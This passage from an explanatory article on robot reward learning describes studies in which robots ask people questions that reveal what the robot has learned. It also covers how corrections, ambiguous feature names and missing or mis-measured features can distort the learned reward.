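| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantages were all significant except its advantage over random trajectories in tabletop accuracy. As in the other experiments, participants were told what to prefer, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

These results show that people can find a robot's questions easy even if the robot never names a feature. The study didn't test whether people learned anything about the reward from answering. Neither paper has compared CRED's clips with the informed prior and explanation.

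### Questions that show what the robot has learned

An efficient question can mislead the person who answers it. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height quickly, the robot might show its owner two clips, one where it carries a dish low and stacks it, and one where it carries the dish high and never stacks it. The owner would reasonably conclude that the robot hadn't learned where dishes go.

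The researchers assume that people read a feature as settled if it stays the same in both clips and as uncertain if it differs. The robot scores each possible question as

(information the answer should give the robot) + λ × (how strongly the question should lead the person to the right belief about what the robot has learned)

A larger λ emphasizes informing the person more. In the dishes example, both clips would end with a correct stack and differ mainly in height. As the robot learns, the first term shrinks, so the robot's later questions mostly show what it knows.

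An online test supported the assumption, as its 50 participants could tell from the questions which features the robot was unsure about. Two small experiments with a real robot arm, each with 10 people, then compared questions chosen by this formula with questions chosen only to inform the robot.

In the second experiment, the researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, though it could still learn where to put the cup. After 12 ordinary questions, participants were unsure whether it had learned any of the three features. After 12 questions chosen by the formula, they correctly recognised, without reading any weights or charts, that it had learned two features but not which cup to pick up. This is one of the few direct tests of whether people can identify what a learned reward is missing.

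Participants also taught the robot to stack dishes and decided when it was ready to work alone. It was usually ready after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six of the revealing questions, but they kept answering the ordinary ones until they reached the limit of 12, apparently never confident enough to stop. In the first experiment, participants rated the robot's final behaviour about equally under both methods (p = .233), so revealing more to the person didn't noticeably slow the robot's learning.

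The questions reveal what the robot has learned, which may be wrong. If it has learned the wrong shelf with high confidence, both clips will show that shelf. The person can choose either clip or answer "I don't know", but can't answer that both are wrong.

### How a correction can go wrong

None of these studies tested what happens when a robot names the wrong feature to a person, but the simulations in *Asking Smarter Questions* show how this error affects learning. If the program wrongly flags a feature that the teacher handled well, it resets that feature's weight to zero and starts with a worse reward than necessary. The delivery robot would discard what four careful deliveries had taught it about jolts and ask the owner to teach it again, while the closeness weight stayed wrong. The owner would probably cooperate, since participants readily followed the correct explanations.

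Even the right name can be ambiguous. When the arm in *Robots That Know What to Ask* was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved as far away as they could. The first group ended up closer to the laptop than they had without an explanation. The researchers suggest showing the intended behaviour alongside the name. Participants were equally divided between these two kinds of guidance.

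People may also correct only what the robot mentions. In the same experiment, naming one feature made participants less consistent about the others. When the robot asked about distance to people, distance to the laptop varied more than three times as much as in the unguided condition. This probably helps explain why the demonstrations damaged the reward under ordinary weighting. With the special β values, the robot largely ignores what those demonstrations imply about unnamed features, which limits the damage.

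Ignoring the other features for too long causes a different problem. In the simulations of preference questions with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. The answers kept increasing the weight of the feature named in the explanation without showing how to balance it against the others. The method also requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1, so if the weight on closeness reaches 0.9, the squares of all the other weights can total only 0.19. A few questions about closeness could therefore stop the robot from crowding people, but many more could leave too little weight on avoiding jolts.

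Some participants noticed the restriction themselves and said they would rather balance the features. The researchers propose widening the instruction as the robot becomes more certain, but they haven't tested when to do this or whether changing the instruction would confuse people.

The hardest mistakes to correct involve features the robot doesn't represent. These methods all start with a list of features, so if spillage isn't on it, the delivery robot can't calculate how much spillage varied between demonstrations or tell the owner that it is unsure about spills. The robot could also overlook a listed feature that matters a great deal in one household, because the language model filters features by what a typical person would consider necessary.

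A listed feature can still measure the wrong thing. In a kitchen demonstration for *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot measured its distance to the stove from the centre of the cooktop, so it could pass close to the edge and still appear to keep away. Even if an owner answered every question about "distance to the stove", the answers would adjust only the weight on that measurement, when the measurement itself needed changing.

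Owners need a way to raise concerns the robot hasn't asked about. A household interface could follow its targeted questions with an open one, such as "Did anything else about that delivery bother you?" If the owner says the robot spilled tea, somebody has to add a way of measuring spills before the robot can learn from another demonstration how much they matter.
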